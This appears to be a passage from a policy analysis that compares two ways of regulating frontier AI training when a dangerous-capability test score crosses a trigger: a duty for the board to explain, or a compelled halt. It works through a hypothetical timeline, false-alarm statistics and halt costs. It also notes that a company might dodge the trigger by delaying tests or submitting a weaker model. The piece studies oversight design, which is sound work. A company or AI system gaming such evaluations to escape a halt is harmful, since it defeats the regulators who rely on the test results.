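| 31 March | Outside testers find that the filter blocks only 96% | The company is still improving its security and filters |
| 12 April | The score reaches 60%, the danger level | The score is still 55% |
| 31 May | The score reaches 67% if the board never changes its mind | The safeguards pass three outside tests, and training resumes |

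The two regimes diverge on 9 March. The regulator gets the same warning under both, but under the first the board may decide that the race with its rival matters more. The duty to explain is useful, because it lets everyone see by 31 March that the board's prediction was wrong. But the regulator still cannot order a halt, and the model reaches the danger level less than two weeks later. If a more cautious board had stopped on 9 March, the outcomes would have been much the same.

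Under the compelled halt, the company can still argue that its rival will get ahead, but it has to persuade two agencies instead of its own board. That argument may be sound if the law does not cover the rival. The AI Futures Project estimates that a general American halt would give China about a year to catch up, so a 12-week halt would use nearly a quarter of that time.

The compelled halt does worse when the alarm is false. A model whose true success rate is 45% has about a 9% chance of scoring 50% or more on 200 tasks. Under the first regime, the board can explain the result and continue training with almost no disruption, while under the second, training stops until the larger test corrects the mistake. With 800 tasks, the same model has only about a 0.25% chance of scoring 50% or more, so training would almost certainly resume within two weeks.

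With this quick second test, the first alarm can be much less reliable. Suppose a halt costs $250 million a week, and stopping a truly dangerous model avoids $10 billion in expected damage. A 12-week halt costs $3 billion, so it yields a net benefit of $7 billion if the danger is real. If false alarms also stopped work for 12 weeks, a compulsory halt would pay off only when more than 30% of alarms were real. If the second test ends false alarms after two weeks, each costs $500 million, and the threshold falls to about 7%, or one in 15.

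Adding test tasks can reduce chance error in a score, but it cannot show that the test measures the right thing. Before forcing a company to pause training, a regulator would need good evidence that a score of 60% predicts serious harm outside the laboratory. It would also need to know that the test measured the model's full ability, and that the safeguards required for resuming training are effective against real attackers.

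A compulsory halt also gives the company more reason to avoid a recorded breach. It could postpone the test or submit a weaker version of the model. The law would therefore have to set the testing schedule, for instance by the amount of computation used in training, and let the testing laboratory choose which version to test. It would also have to require the laboratory to report directly to the regulator and bar the company from replacing the laboratory after a bad result.

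There is no record for AI models comparable to the one GAO used to judge the American capital rules. Regulators could begin to build one by at first requiring companies only to explain a breach of the trigger, rather than pause. After each breach, regulators could see whether a larger test confirmed the score and whether the company's predictions about its safeguards came true.
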